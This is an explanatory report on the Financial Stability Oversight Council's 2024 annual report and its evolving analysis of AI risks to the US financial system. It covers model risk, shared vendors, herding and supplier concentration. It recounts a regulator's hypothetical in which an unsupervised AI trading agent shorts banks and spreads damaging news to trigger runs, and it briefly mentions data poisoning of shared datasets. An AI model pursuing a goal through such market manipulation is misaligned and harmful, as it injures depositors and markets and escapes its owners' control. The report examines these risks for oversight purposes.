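# The Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2024 annual report on AI risks to the financial system

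## The Council and its first warning about AI in 2023

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings together the heads of the main US financial regulators to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. On 6 December 2024, the Council released its 2024 annual report, the last under Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen. In it, the Council expanded a warning about artificial intelligence (AI) that it had first given in December 2023. The earlier warning was three pages long and dealt mostly with what AI could do to a single bank or borrower.

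### What the Council is and what it can do

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main legislative response to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The Council's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) begins by restating the Council's three statutory purposes, which are to identify risks to US financial stability, to promote market discipline by ending any expectation among shareholders, creditors and trading partners that the government will rescue a failing company, and to respond to emerging threats. The Act covers risks from the distress or ordinary business of large banks and other financial companies, as well as risks from outside the financial marketplace. Including outside risks is useful for AI because most companies that build AI models or rent out computing power are not financial firms.

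The Council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary; the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the National Credit Union Administration; and an independent insurance expert whom the President appoints for six years. Five more members advise without a vote: the directors of the Office of Financial Research and the Federal Insurance Office, and three state officials who supervise insurance, banking and securities.

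The law requires the Council's annual report to describe the Council's activities, review significant market and regulatory developments, name potential emerging threats, and explain any formal decisions to place particular companies or payment systems under extra regulation. The report must also recommend ways to make US markets sounder and more competitive and to maintain investors' confidence. The voting members approve the text and send the leaders of Congress a statement that its recommendations should be "fully addressed". All ten voting members signed the 2023 statement.

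The report carries some weight as the joint position of ten regulators, but it does not bind banks. A bank has to change its practice only when one of its own regulators writes a rule or insists on the change during supervision.

The Council has other tools, but most of them also work through persuasion. After consulting a regulator and inviting public comment, it can formally recommend that the regulator impose new or stricter standards on a financial activity, but the regulator can decline. If no regulator has authority over the companies concerned, the Council can ask Congress to legislate. Its strongest power is designation, which lets members put a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. They rarely come close to using it. In a July 2026 audit, the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that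 the committee responsible for designations had not met in the five years under review, although its charter requires quarterly meetings. The Financial Stability Oversight Council explained that no company had come up for designation.

### How the Council analyses risk

On 3 November 2023, six weeks before their first AI warning, the members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council adopted a general account of how they identify risks to financial stability. The vote was unanimous, according to the Treasury Department's *FSOC Approves Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risks*. The Council's *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response* (2023) defines financial stability as the system's resilience to events that could impair its ability to support economic activity, for example by moving payments, allocating resources and managing risks.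 An event becomes a "threat" to stability when it could *substantially* impair that ability.

The framework is built around what the Council calls vulnerabilities, features of the financial system that could turn a shock into wider damage. It lists eight:

- leverage, meaning debt and similar obligations that magnify losses;
- liquidity risk and maturity mismatch, where a firm owes money soon but holds assets that it cannot quickly sell at a good price;
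- interconnections between firms;
- operational risks, including cyberattacks;
- complexity or opacity;
- inadequate risk management;
- concentration of exposures or important services in a few entities;
- "destabilizing activities", such as lawful trading practices that sharply raise volatility.

Vulnerabilities cause harm only when something goes wrong, so the Council also describes four channels through which a shock is most likely to spread and identifies the vulnerabilities that contribute to each.

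| Channel | How trouble spreads | Vulnerabilities that feed it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | A firm defaults or an asset loses value, and everyone who lent to the firm or holds the asset takes a loss | Leverage, interconnections, concentration |
| Asset liquidation | Firms under pressure sell in a hurry, prices drop, and the drop forces others to sell | Leverage, liquidity risk and maturity mismatch |
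| Critical function or service | A service that many firms rely on stops, and no substitute is ready at a similar price and scale | Interconnections, operational risks, concentration |
| Contagion | People notice that other firms resemble the one in trouble and pull their money from those too | Interconnections, complexity or opacity |

The framework is not binding, and some of the 37 responses to the draft were critical. Some commenters called the term "destabilizing activities" circular. Several others wanted numerical thresholds at which a vulnerability would count as a threat, but the Council refused because a figure that helps in one sector may be irrelevant in another. This left the members free to list a technology such as AI as a vulnerability based on judgement, without first measuring how much damage it could do.

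In March 2026, under Yellen's successor, Scott Bessent, the Council proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to rescind the 2023 framework. It also proposed to drop the term "destabilizing activities" because it was circular, as commenters had complained, and to reserve the word "threat" for impairments that could severely damage the broader economy. After the Council's July meeting, the Treasury Department (2026) reported that work on the final version was continuing. The 2023 framework was in effect when the Council issued both of its AI warnings under Yellen.

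### Risk to a firm and risk to the system

A bank can fail without hurting anyone beyond its own shareholders and lenders. Its customers move elsewhere and its competitors take over the business. Microprudential rules guard against this kind of failure and concern the soundness of single firms. Macroprudential policy guards against systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads from firm to firm until households and businesses can no longer borrow or make payments.

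The bank failures of March 2023, which fill much of that year's annual report, show how problems at individual firms can spread through the financial system. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had managed their risks badly and relied heavily on deposits above the insured limit. Their depositors withdrew more than 20 percent of the money in a single day. Customers then looked for other banks with similar business models, and First Republic Bank, which had one, lost nearly 60 percent of its deposits within five to seven business days. It took joint action by the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to stop the contagion.

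Much of the discussion of AI in finance concerns model risk, which is the possibility that a firm will lose money because a model is wrong or because someone misuses it. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates. Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which applicants will repay a car loan, using only records from years when almost everyone had a job. In a recession the model will underestimate defaults, and the bank will have lent too much at too low an interest rate. If the model is accurate but a manager uses it to price small-business loans, which it wasn't designed for, the bank may lose just as much. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), even a sound model can carry high model risk if a bank misapplies it.

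The guidance in force in 2023 dated from 2011. Both that version and the 2026 one cover how a bank should manage its own models. Under the 2026 text, banks should consider model risk "in aggregate", including the chance that several models fail together because they share data or assumptions, but this refers to the models of one bank. If forty lenders had all bought the faulty car-loan model from the same supplier, each could follow the guidance without knowing that the other thirty-nine used it too.

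### The AI analysis in the 2023 report

The members approved the 2023 report on 14 December. It covers 14 vulnerabilities, including, for the first time, the use of AI in financial services, which it labels an "emerging vulnerability". The report groups AI with the market for US government debt, cybersecurity and outside service providers. The members added AI then because financial firms had been using it more and more for years, and the arrival of generative AI tools early in 2023 looked likely to speed this up. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, code or images, from patterns learned in large datasets.

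The Council defined AI loosely as machines doing things that people once thought required human intelligence. It conceded that this definition has no clear boundary and could arguably include some forms of regression analysis, a statistical technique that banks have used for decades. If nobody can draw a line between AI and ordinary quantitative modelling, then rules written for ordinary models plausibly apply to AI as well, and the Council relied on that conclusion. The uses it had in mind were mostly routine, such as catching fraud, answering customers, reviewing documents, and deciding on consumer credit. Some institutions used AI extensively and others barely at all.

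The first difficulty is explainability, the degree to which people can tell how an AI system turned its inputs into its output. Many systems do poorly on it. A bank that cannot tell how a model works has trouble judging whether the model is conceptually sound or has only been right so far. Such a model may also produce biased or inaccurate results that go unnoticed. The Council worried mainly about lending, where a model that rejects applicants from some group more often than it should may break fair-lending law. The more complex the model, the harder the error is to find and correct. The Council noted that every technique for explaining models has weaknesses. It placed the responsibility on the institution that uses the AI, with regulators checking that the institution meets it.

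In traditional modelling, a person usually decides beforehand which variables to include and how to use them. Many AI systems determine more of this from the data, so flaws in the data affect the model itself as well as its results. The data may also be less structured, such as documents instead of tables, and may need processing more often. Because AI is good at finding complex relationships, it can also find ones that don't exist. This is a result of overfitting, in which a model fits the records it learned from so closely that it does badly on new cases. A credit model, for example, might in effect memorise the quirks of past borrowers and then misjudge new ones. The Council called for controls on the quality, security, privacy and timeliness of data, and on the legal right to use it, with particular care when customer data goes to a model that an outside company runs.

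The Council discussed generative AI separately. Generative AI can give wrong answers in fluent, convincing prose, and only an expert may notice the subtle errors. It may answer the same question differently on different days. Users often do not know which sources an answer draws on or how the system weighted them. The Council's strongest warning was that a bank may understand and control so little of the training data that proper data governance "may not be possible". This is awkward because the Council otherwise trusts banks to manage AI with the controls they already have.

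The Council looked to existing measures to address the risks. It observed that general risk-management requirements apply to any technology and that fair-lending rules apply to any method of making loans. It described the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, had released in January 2023. It also cited President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The Council itself recommended only monitoring AI and building expertise.

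The analysis is lopsided compared with the previous month's framework. It covers opacity, weak risk management and operational risk, but none of the four channels. The Council did not trace how a bad model at one bank would hurt another bank, or what would happen if many firms relied on the same model. It described harm only to the institution that trusted the model's output and the consumer who was wrongly refused a loan.

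In its section on AI, the Council's 2023 report treated dependence on outside vendors as a matter of data protection. Two pages later, in its discussion of outside service providers, it identified reliance on cloud computing companies as a potential risk to financial stability and cited an industry survey in which 98 percent of financial organisations used some form of cloud computing. The Council could have drawn on this material to make a wider argument about AI. Its narrow focus is defensible, since the technology was new to most banks and the Council claimed only that the vulnerability was emerging. But a warning about financial stability needs to explain how problems at individual firms could threaten the financial system, and the 2023 report did not.

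### Yellen and Gensler at the December meeting

*Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen* (Yellen, 2023), the prepared text of her speech before the vote, lists four areas where the Council would continue its work in the coming year. AI is third, after the new framework and climate risk and ahead of cybersecurity. Yellen said that financial firms might adopt AI faster and that the Council would monitor the technology to respond to new risks. She also said that responsible innovation could bring benefits such as greater efficiency, and that existing risk management principles should apply. Condon (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, interpreted her remarks as a signal that AI would be a top priority for regulators in 2024, but the prepared text is milder and stays close to the Council's own analysis.

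Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, supported the report. In *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Gensler (2023) divided the problems with AI into "micro" and "macro". The report covered the micro problems of explainability, bias and accuracy, but he said the macro problem "goes beyond that discussion".

He argues that AI needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, which favours large suppliers, so a few base models or data providers may come to dominate. Other companies were already building their products on such models. If many financial firms take their signals from the same base model, they may make similar decisions at the same time, which economists call herding. American Banker's *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI* (2023) quotes a phrase he added when he spoke, "and they may not even know it". A fund manager who buys software from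 one company and a bank that buys from another cannot easily discover that both products use the same model.

Gensler had already written about this in a 2020 paper on deep learning and financial stability with Lily Bailey, which he cited. He offered no evidence that this kind of herding had happened, and described only what AI "could" do. His argument depends on a few models coming to dominate and on firms using them for decisions that move markets, but he did not try to measure either condition. The second condition matters because a shared model is much less worrying if firms use it to summarise documents than if they use it to decide when to sell.

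He said regulators would have to update the guidance on model risk, but that even then it "will not be sufficient", because it mainly addresses risks inside single firms. The Council's member agencies had the same limitation, since each generally regulates particular entities or activities. He asked his colleagues to think instead about how much the whole financial system might come to depend on one AI model or one data provider.

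## The Council's work on AI during 2024

Three months after the Council's first warning, the Treasury published a report on AI in finance that did not discuss Gensler's question about shared models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given the department 150 days to set out best practices for managing AI-specific cybersecurity risks, and the report covers only those risks and fraud. Its introduction lists financial stability among the issues it does not address. The report is still relevant to the Council's work because officials had asked firms how they were managing AI.

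### What firms told the Treasury

The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) is based on 42 interviews from late 2023. Officials spoke to financial institutions of all sizes, trade associations, consultants, technology companies and sellers of anti-fraud and security products. The participants did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. The Treasury cautioned that the findings reflect the participants' perceptions and are not an authoritative measure of how much firms use AI.

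Many institutions had added AI to their existing procedures for managing models, technology, legal compliance and outside suppliers. Some said these procedures might be inadequate for generative AI, which the Treasury gave as a reason firms were adopting it slowly. Many began with low-risk tools, such as coding assistants. Most of the firms described explainability as a challenge, so they limited generative AI to tasks where they were unlikely to have to explain its output. The Treasury saw no comprehensive framework for testing and auditing such opaque systems.

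The gap between large and small institutions was also widening. One firm had about 400 employees working on AI for fraud prevention, while smaller ones lacked the staff and data to build models and relied on suppliers. One large firm had trained models entirely on its own records and estimated that the models had cut fraud by half. A small bank sees too few frauds to do the same, and financial firms share little fraud data with one another. The Treasury expected criminals to move on to smaller firms after large ones shut them out.

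Many institutions reported that some of their AI came from their suppliers' suppliers, and the Treasury found that these chains made it harder to track data or verify a system's results. Firms wanted something like a nutrition label, showing what data a model had been trained on and what would happen to any data they submitted. The problem of indirect suppliers is close to Gensler's concern about firms sharing a model without knowing it, but the Treasury treated it as a matter for each firm's own risk management.

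However, many of the industry experts interviewed thought that firms could manage most AI-related cyber risks as they manage those of other computer systems. Every participant said that existing regulation allowed prudent innovation. Firms that hope to avoid new rules have a reason to say this, so their admissions about their own controls are more informative.

### The AI Working Group

At the staff level, the Council worked on AI through its Systemic Risk Committee, where staff from all the member agencies share information about markets and emerging risks. The committee convened an AI Working Group. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), the group was to monitor developments in AI and understand whether oversight structures were keeping up with the risks.

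The group explored how important uses of AI might affect financial stability and took part in a "scenario-based exploratory discussion". In such an exercise, people imagine an event, such as the failure of a popular AI supplier, and talk through the consequences. The Council does not say in the annual report which uses the group examined, what scenario it discussed or who ran the exercise. It does say that the group identified potential risks and assessed their impact on the sector, so the report's chapter on AI probably draws on this work.

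The minutes of the December meeting, which the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2024) approved the following month, are no more specific. Sandra Lee, the Treasury's Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Council, told members that the agencies had improved their coordination and built up their capacity on AI. She reported no findings from the scenario discussion. Outsiders can tell that the agencies were talking to each other but cannot judge the analysis.

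### Yellen's speech of 6 June

The Council's most visible work on AI was a conference on 6 and 7 June, held with the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Lee told the audience in *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council* that the Council had not hosted a conference like it in almost a decade. People from more than 75 public and private organisations took part.

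Yellen opened her keynote by saying that the financial sector had benefited from AI, broadly defined, for years. AI's predictions supported forecasting and portfolio management, and its anomaly detection helped fight fraud and illicit finance. Firms had also automated many customer services. She said newer systems that process language, recognise images or generate content could make financial services cheaper and easier to access.

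She used the Council's November 2023 Analytic Framework to describe the risks. She named the complexity and opacity of AI models, and risk management that fails to account for AI. She said interconnections could emerge as many market participants rely on the same data and models. Concentration among the companies that develop models, supply data and rent out cloud computing could add to firms' existing risks from outside providers. Insufficient or faulty data could carry old biases into financial decisions or introduce new ones.

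Yellen, as chair, took up the argument Gensler had made in December when she cited interconnections and concentration. She did not explain how a shared model would turn a shock into losses at many firms.

Yellen then said that regulators were "not starting from scratch", because they already had guidance on model risk and on managing outside suppliers. She added that they also faced new issues. Her claim is most convincing for problems inside a single bank, since a supervisor can already tell a lender to test its credit model, whoever built it. It is less convincing for the interconnections and concentration she had just described, which guidance written for single banks does not cover. Some firms had also told her department that their existing procedures might not cover generative AI.

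Yellen's most concrete idea for the Council was scenario analysis, in which regulators or firms imagine how events might unfold and work out the consequences. Because AI and its uses were changing so quickly, she said, the method could help them identify future vulnerabilities and decide how to make the system more resilient. It suits a technology with a short history because, unlike statistical forecasting, it doesn't require past cases. But it doesn't show how likely an imagined event is, and people can only test for dangers that occur to them. Yellen said that scenario analysis "could also be beneficial", but she announced no exercise and assigned no agency to run one.

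The Treasury formally requested comment from the public, including financial institutions, consumers, advocates and academics, on the current uses, opportunities and risks of AI in financial services. It later published a report on the replies. Its Federal Insurance Office also planned a roundtable on insurers' use of AI, including ways to protect consumers from discrimination. The Council planned to keep monitoring AI, exchanging information and helping supervisors build expertise, much as it had recommended in 2023.

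### Hsu on agents and accountability

Michael Hsu, then acting Comptroller of the Currency and a voting member of the Council, gave the other keynote by livestream. His agency, the OCC (2024), released written remarks that expanded on the talk. In *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, Hsu (2024) argued that AI could threaten financial stability whether people use it as a tool or as a weapon, and that the two dangers need different defences.

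Hsu feared that firms using AI as a tool would adopt it faster than they could develop controls. He pointed to derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset or rate. Between 2002 and 2005, derivatives trading outgrew the largest dealers' capacity to confirm trades by hand, and a backlog built up. Dealers put off fixing the problem partly because they feared that slowing down would lose them business. Hsu concluded that firms racing to compete can hardly tell when they ought to pause, so they should choose the stopping points beforehand.

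He placed those points between three stages of use. AI begins as an *input*, supplying information to a person who makes the decision. It then becomes a *co-pilot*, helping the person do more and act faster. Finally, as an *agent*, it carries out decisions on people's behalf. Hsu took the sequence from electronic trading, where computers first displayed information to traders, later guided their actions and eventually traded on their own under programmed instructions. The last stage made flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes, much more likely, and guarding against them takes far more elaborate controls than displaying prices does.

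A bank would therefore move to each new stage only when proper controls were in place and it was clear who was accountable. This advice is practical, and a supervisor could check whether a bank had followed it. But the competition that Hsu blamed for weak controls would also tempt banks to move ahead too early, so the plan depends on supervisors being willing to stop them.

Hsu then discussed the use of AI as a weapon, including for fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation. In 2023, a fake Bloomberg account had posted an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, and the stock market fell briefly before people established that it was false. He also described what he called the nightmare scenario for financial stability, in which someone programs an AI agent to maximise stock returns. The agent studies market history and finds that the worst crashes coincide with bank runs, that runs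 coincide with prominent bad news about a bank, and that viral posts spread bad news easily. It shorts several banks, so that it profits if their shares fall, and then spreads information to set off runs on them.

Nobody in this scenario intends to harm a bank. The agent chooses the plan because its goal rewards the result and its instructions don't rule out the method. Hsu found the scenario "uncomfortably plausible given the state of today's markets and technology". He had no case of an agent doing this, but the parts were familiar. Depositors had fled from one bank to another in March 2023, and the Pentagon picture showed that a fabricated post could move prices. The scenario also requires an owner who lets the agent trade and publish without supervision, which Hsu's last gate should prevent. One agent could be enough, whereas the worry about shared models depends on many firms using the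 same system.

Hsu thought AI also made it easier for people to disclaim responsibility when something went wrong. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him, and lost. Hsu agreed with the ruling but noted that the airline, though responsible, was far less able to fix the chatbot than the company running the underlying language model.

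Hsu proposed a "shared responsibility" model for banks that buy AI, like the one in cloud computing, where the provider and the customer divide the duties of operation, maintenance and security according to the service purchased. For AI, the division would have to cover the computing infrastructure, the model and the application built on it. He doubted that contracts and lawsuits alone could enforce this arrangement. He mentioned alternatives, including an industry body with power over its members and a rule that splits the cost of reimbursing victims, as the United Kingdom has for some payment fraud. He thought the Council could help by coordinating the agencies, organising research and making recommendations to Congress.

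### The panels

Many of the same issues came up on both days. The Brookings Institution's summary of the event, *AI and financial stability*, quotes Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, on the danger of herding. She said that if firms rely on the same kind of data and the same few algorithms, "everyone is going to be acting in lockstep", and recalled how dangerous herd behaviour had proved in 2008. She also thought the risk of an AI system inventing an answer was serious enough to justify an outright ban on some high-stakes uses. Keith Toney, an executive at Discover, a credit-card company and bank, was more worried about what happens to a firm that depends on a single cloud provider if an attacker breaks into that provider.

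Fabio Natalucci of the International Monetary Fund suggested that regulators find out whether AI amounts to "an amplification of old mechanisms" that work faster. Herding and bank runs are old, and regulators have rules meant to limit the damage from them. If AI only speeds them up, regulators could ask whether those rules still work when a run takes an hour instead of a day. If AI creates dangers of a different kind, adjusting the existing rules may not help, and Natalucci accepted that regulators might need new models of risk. Allen's lockstep looks like an old mechanism. Hsu's agent is harder to classify because it starts a familiar kind of run in a new way.

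Terah Lyons, JPMorgan Chase's global head of AI policy, saw a need for "clarified guidance" from regulators on how companies should implement AI responsibly. Some participants wanted more consistent rules across American states and between countries. These remarks complicate Yellen's reassurance about existing frameworks, because a bank may know that the guidance on model risk applies to its chatbot without knowing what would satisfy an examiner.

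Erie Meyer, chief technologist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said regulators needed "the right talent in the room" to understand how firms work and where to look for risks. Jo Ann Barefoot of the Alliance for Innovative Regulation encouraged regulators to use AI themselves, for instance to examine banks for unfair lending. Aaron Klein of Brookings recalled that in 2007 regulators cited the absence of bank failures as proof that banks had never been safer. He asked whether AI would have led them to respond differently.

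### AI's place on the agenda

Yellen told the conference that AI had moved "toward the top" of the agendas of the Treasury and the Council. In its annual report six months later, the Council names four priorities for 2024: nonbank finance, the market for US government debt, climate-related financial risk and digital assets. AI appears instead in a separate list of five specific efforts, where it comes second, between improvements to the Systemic Risk Committee and a study of mortgage companies.

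On 23 February, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2024) discussed its priorities for 2024 in a closed session. The U.S. Treasury's *Readout* (2024) of that meeting lists AI among the subjects for "monitoring and engagement", together with cyber resilience and the companies that process payments and settle trades. Yellen may have meant that AI had become a higher priority since then, but it was not on the agenda when the members met in private on 6 December. That agenda consisted of hedge funds, life insurers and mortgage servicers.

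Staff gave the members figures on some of those subjects. They reported that large hedge funds had $9.6 trillion in gross assets by mid-2024, $1.2 trillion more than a year earlier, and that borrowing had largely supported the recent growth. The Council published no similar figure for how many firms relied on the same AI model. This lack of data may help explain why AI ranked lower, but it is also a reason to start collecting the data.

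In the public session that followed, Gensler warned again that risks would grow if several thousand financial firms relied on a small number of base models, according to the Council's minutes. Yellen cited the Treasury's March report on cybersecurity, which had expressly excluded financial stability, as her example of recent progress on AI.

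## How the 2024 report says AI could destabilise the financial system

The Council's 2024 annual report has a section of about three pages on AI. It begins with the problems that AI can cause a single firm, much as the 2023 report did. It then explains how those problems could reach many firms at once.

### The definition and the five risk factors

In 2023 the Council used a loose definition of AI. In 2024 it used the one in federal law, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Executive Order 14110) had also used. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the definition remains law because Congress enacted it. It is still broad enough to include an ordinary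 credit-scoring model. The Council added that people generally need to know the details of a particular application to understand its risks.

In a short discussion of generative AI, the Council warned that the large datasets behind it may contain false or biased material, which makes its analysis worse. Even with flawless data, a large language model (a system trained on text to produce more text) can "hallucinate", or present something false as fact.

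The Council listed five risk factors, all carried over from its 2023 analysis: poor explainability, data that is hard to control, weak performance in new conditions, reliance on outside suppliers, and bias.

According to the Council, these factors may threaten firms' soundness, investor protection and market integrity, which "could lead to potential financial stability risks". A page later, the report explains how harm to firms could spread to the financial system, which the 2023 report did not do.

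### Shared models and herding

The Council worried about several institutions relying on "the same vendor, similar data, common assumptions, or methodologies". The likely results it named were correlated outputs, for example in credit risk assessments, and herding among firms, for example in trading positions.

The earlier example of forty lenders with the same faulty car-loan model shows how the correlation would work. When unemployment rises, they all discover their losses and tighten their standards at the same time, so a borrower rejected by one lender has no other lender to turn to.

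AI used in trading could cause damage within hours. If many funds' systems respond to the same news by selling, prices drop, and lenders who hold the falling assets as security ask the funds for more cash. The funds sell more to raise it, which pushes prices down again. The Council wrote that herding could "exacerbate funding and liquidity pressures during crisis periods". This is the asset-liquidation channel from its 2023 framework, although the Council does not make that connection in the AI section.

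An example with invented numbers shows why sharing a model matters even if the shared model is no worse than the ones it replaces. Suppose 100 banks each have a 2 percent chance per year of a serious model error. They might each build their own model, split equally among five suppliers, or all use one model. Assume separate models fail independently and a faulty model fails at every bank using it.

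| Arrangement | Expected number of banks with an error | Chance that no bank has one | Chance that 20 or more do | Chance that all 100 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models | 2 | 13% | About 1 in 10^14 | Practically zero |
| Five models, 20 banks each | 2 | 90% | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion |
| One shared model | 2 | 98% | 2% | 2% |

In every row, an average of two banks a year get into trouble. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would find the same 2 percent risk at each and no reason to prefer one arrangement over another. A supervisor who went by experience might even prefer the single model, because nothing goes wrong in 98 years out of 100. Using five suppliers makes a total failure almost impossible, but makes it more likely that some group of 20 banks gets into trouble together.

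Real banks would fall somewhere between these rows. Two banks with the same model may feed it different customer records and set different thresholds for approving a loan, so an error need not hurt both equally. Separately built models may also fail together if their builders used similar data. Even a serious model error need not make a bank fail, because a well-capitalised bank can absorb the losses from a bad year of car loans.

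### Hidden links and faulty data

The Council argued that complexity makes it harder to notice when an AI system is weak or not working as intended, and to tell how different firms' systems are connected. A pension fund might divide its money among five managers to spread its risk, without knowing that all five rely on the same model. All five would then lose money at the same time. Once investors realised that such links existed but could not tell which firms had them, they might pull their money from sound firms as well as weak ones.

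In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) extends the concern about opacity. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand the agents or predict their actions. People would then learn less from prices about what an asset is worth. His argument is theoretical, but it suggests that opacity could harm a market even if every agent works as its owner intended.

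A fault in shared data can also affect many firms. In an attack called data poisoning, someone plants false records in a widely used dataset, which can alter every model built from it. The Council noted that such an attack could happen at any stage of development and hit several institutions at once. An honest mistake could do the same. If a data supplier wrongly marked thousands of repaid loans as defaults, every lender using those records would turn away good customers. A lender that tested its model against the same records might not notice the error.

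### Suppliers that firms cannot replace

When many firms depend on a few AI suppliers, a supplier's mistaken assumptions can spread to all of its customers. A supplier can also stop working. If a company that screens card payments for fraud goes offline, its client banks must block payments or let them through unchecked, unless they have a substitute ready. The Council warned that firms have few ways to protect themselves when a service is important and hard to replace.

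The Council thought errors were more likely to spread among smaller banks and credit unions, which may lack the staff to investigate a supplier or the expertise to understand its methods. It also said that small institutions have less power to negotiate contracts and are less able to leave a supplier that performs badly. Yet they increasingly rely on outside companies for essential work such as lending and compliance. The failure of one credit union would not threaten the financial system, so the Council's concern makes sense only if many small institutions make the same mistake at once. Their shared dependence on suppliers would allow that.

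The report's section on service providers describes a failure at a shared supplier. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Financial firms reported trouble with websites, mobile banking, cash machines, trading software and payments. Many of these firms did not run the faulty software themselves but depended on a supplier that did.

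The case involved neither an attacker nor AI, but it shows that one company's mistake can disrupt many financial firms within hours, even if they had not thought of that company as critical. It also shows that a widespread outage need not become a crisis. The effects varied from firm to firm, and the Council reported disruption but no collapses. Firms also knew that something had broken, whereas a faulty credit model could approve bad loans for years before anyone noticed.

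### Attackers with AI tools

Criminals and hostile governments can use AI even if banks do not. The Council expected generative AI to help them trick employees, write malicious software, find weaknesses in computer systems and spread disinformation. It acknowledged that such attacks are not new, but thought AI would let less skilled people carry them out. Banks also use AI to defend themselves, and some reported that it had reduced false alarms about fraud.

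Deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images of people, are a particular problem for banks that confirm identity by voice or face. A fraudster could use one to take over a customer's account or open an account for someone who does not exist. Most such frauds hurt one bank and its customers. The financial system is in more danger from a fake that many people believe at once, such as a video in which a central banker appears to announce that a large bank is insolvent. The Council warned that fabricated statements by public figures could move markets.

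But disinformation doesn't require AI. In the report's cybersecurity section, the Council described how LockBit, a criminal group that locks up victims' data for ransom, claimed to have stolen several terabytes of data from the Federal Reserve. The data actually came from a US bank. The Council did not estimate how much more often such lies would succeed with AI.

### How the analysis changed from 2023

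In 2024, the Council made AI's effects on the whole financial system the core of its AI section. The 2023 report made no argument about herding or shared AI suppliers, and its longest passages covered explainability, data and the faults of generative AI. The 2024 report describes those faults in a few sentences and omits the earlier warnings about inconsistent answers and unknown sources. It mentions fair lending, a recurring concern in 2023, only in part of one bullet point.

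The Council also dropped the 2023 report's passage on how existing requirements apply to AI. It gave no reason, but the omission fits the new argument, since those requirements mostly deal with individual firms. The change suited the Council's job of monitoring the whole financial system, though a bank seeking guidance on its chatbot would learn more from the 2023 report.

Much of the report's new material resembles Gensler's warning about thousands of firms relying on a few base models, which he repeated on 6 December 2024, according to Financial Stability Oversight Council minutes. His warning is more specific than the report, which mostly discusses vendors. Someone who counted only vendors could think the market was diverse even if all the vendors used the same base model.

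### Evidence on concentration

The AI section contains no figures on how many institutions use AI, how many depend on any one supplier, or how much they might lose. It cites no case in which AI caused herding. The Council said that concentration can be difficult to detect when complex systems do not reveal their sources. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) similarly quotes the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on its "even more limited view" of AI use at lightly regulated institutions. This difficulty is a good reason for the missing numbers, but it also means the Council could not tell whether concentration was already dangerous.

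*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites web-traffic data in which one provider had 80.5 percent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. It also cites a 2025 survey in which three providers received 88 percent of businesses' spending on AI models. Neither figure is specific to finance or shows how many firms use the models for decisions that move markets.

Gensler's scenario, in which thousands of market participants use one base model, is clearly possible. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 AI agents that traded real cryptocurrency for their users over 21 days in February and March 2026, all running on Qwen3-235B. They traded 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy largely as a joke or a gamble, so the example provides little evidence about banks.

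Central bankers have kept repeating the warning. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputy governor Sarah Breeden feared AI agents would amplify volatility if they reacted in unison. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr (2026) raised a similar concern in November in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that his concern was about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data.

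Barr also feared that AI agents acting for bank customers could withdraw deposits too quickly for existing safeguards, a danger the Council's AI section had not mentioned. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 percent of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk. Their worries included cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI projects and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. The survey therefore only weakly supports the Council's argument about shared models, because people can fear an AI investment bust without expecting shared models to cause herding.

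### Evidence on herding

Language models herded less than people in laboratory experiments, which is somewhat reassuring. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. In these experiments, a trader has private information about an asset, sees what others have done, and must decide which to trust. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their private information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the finance professionals in the original experiment. Cascades, in which traders ignore their own information and copy the crowd, made up 0 to 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of the humans'.

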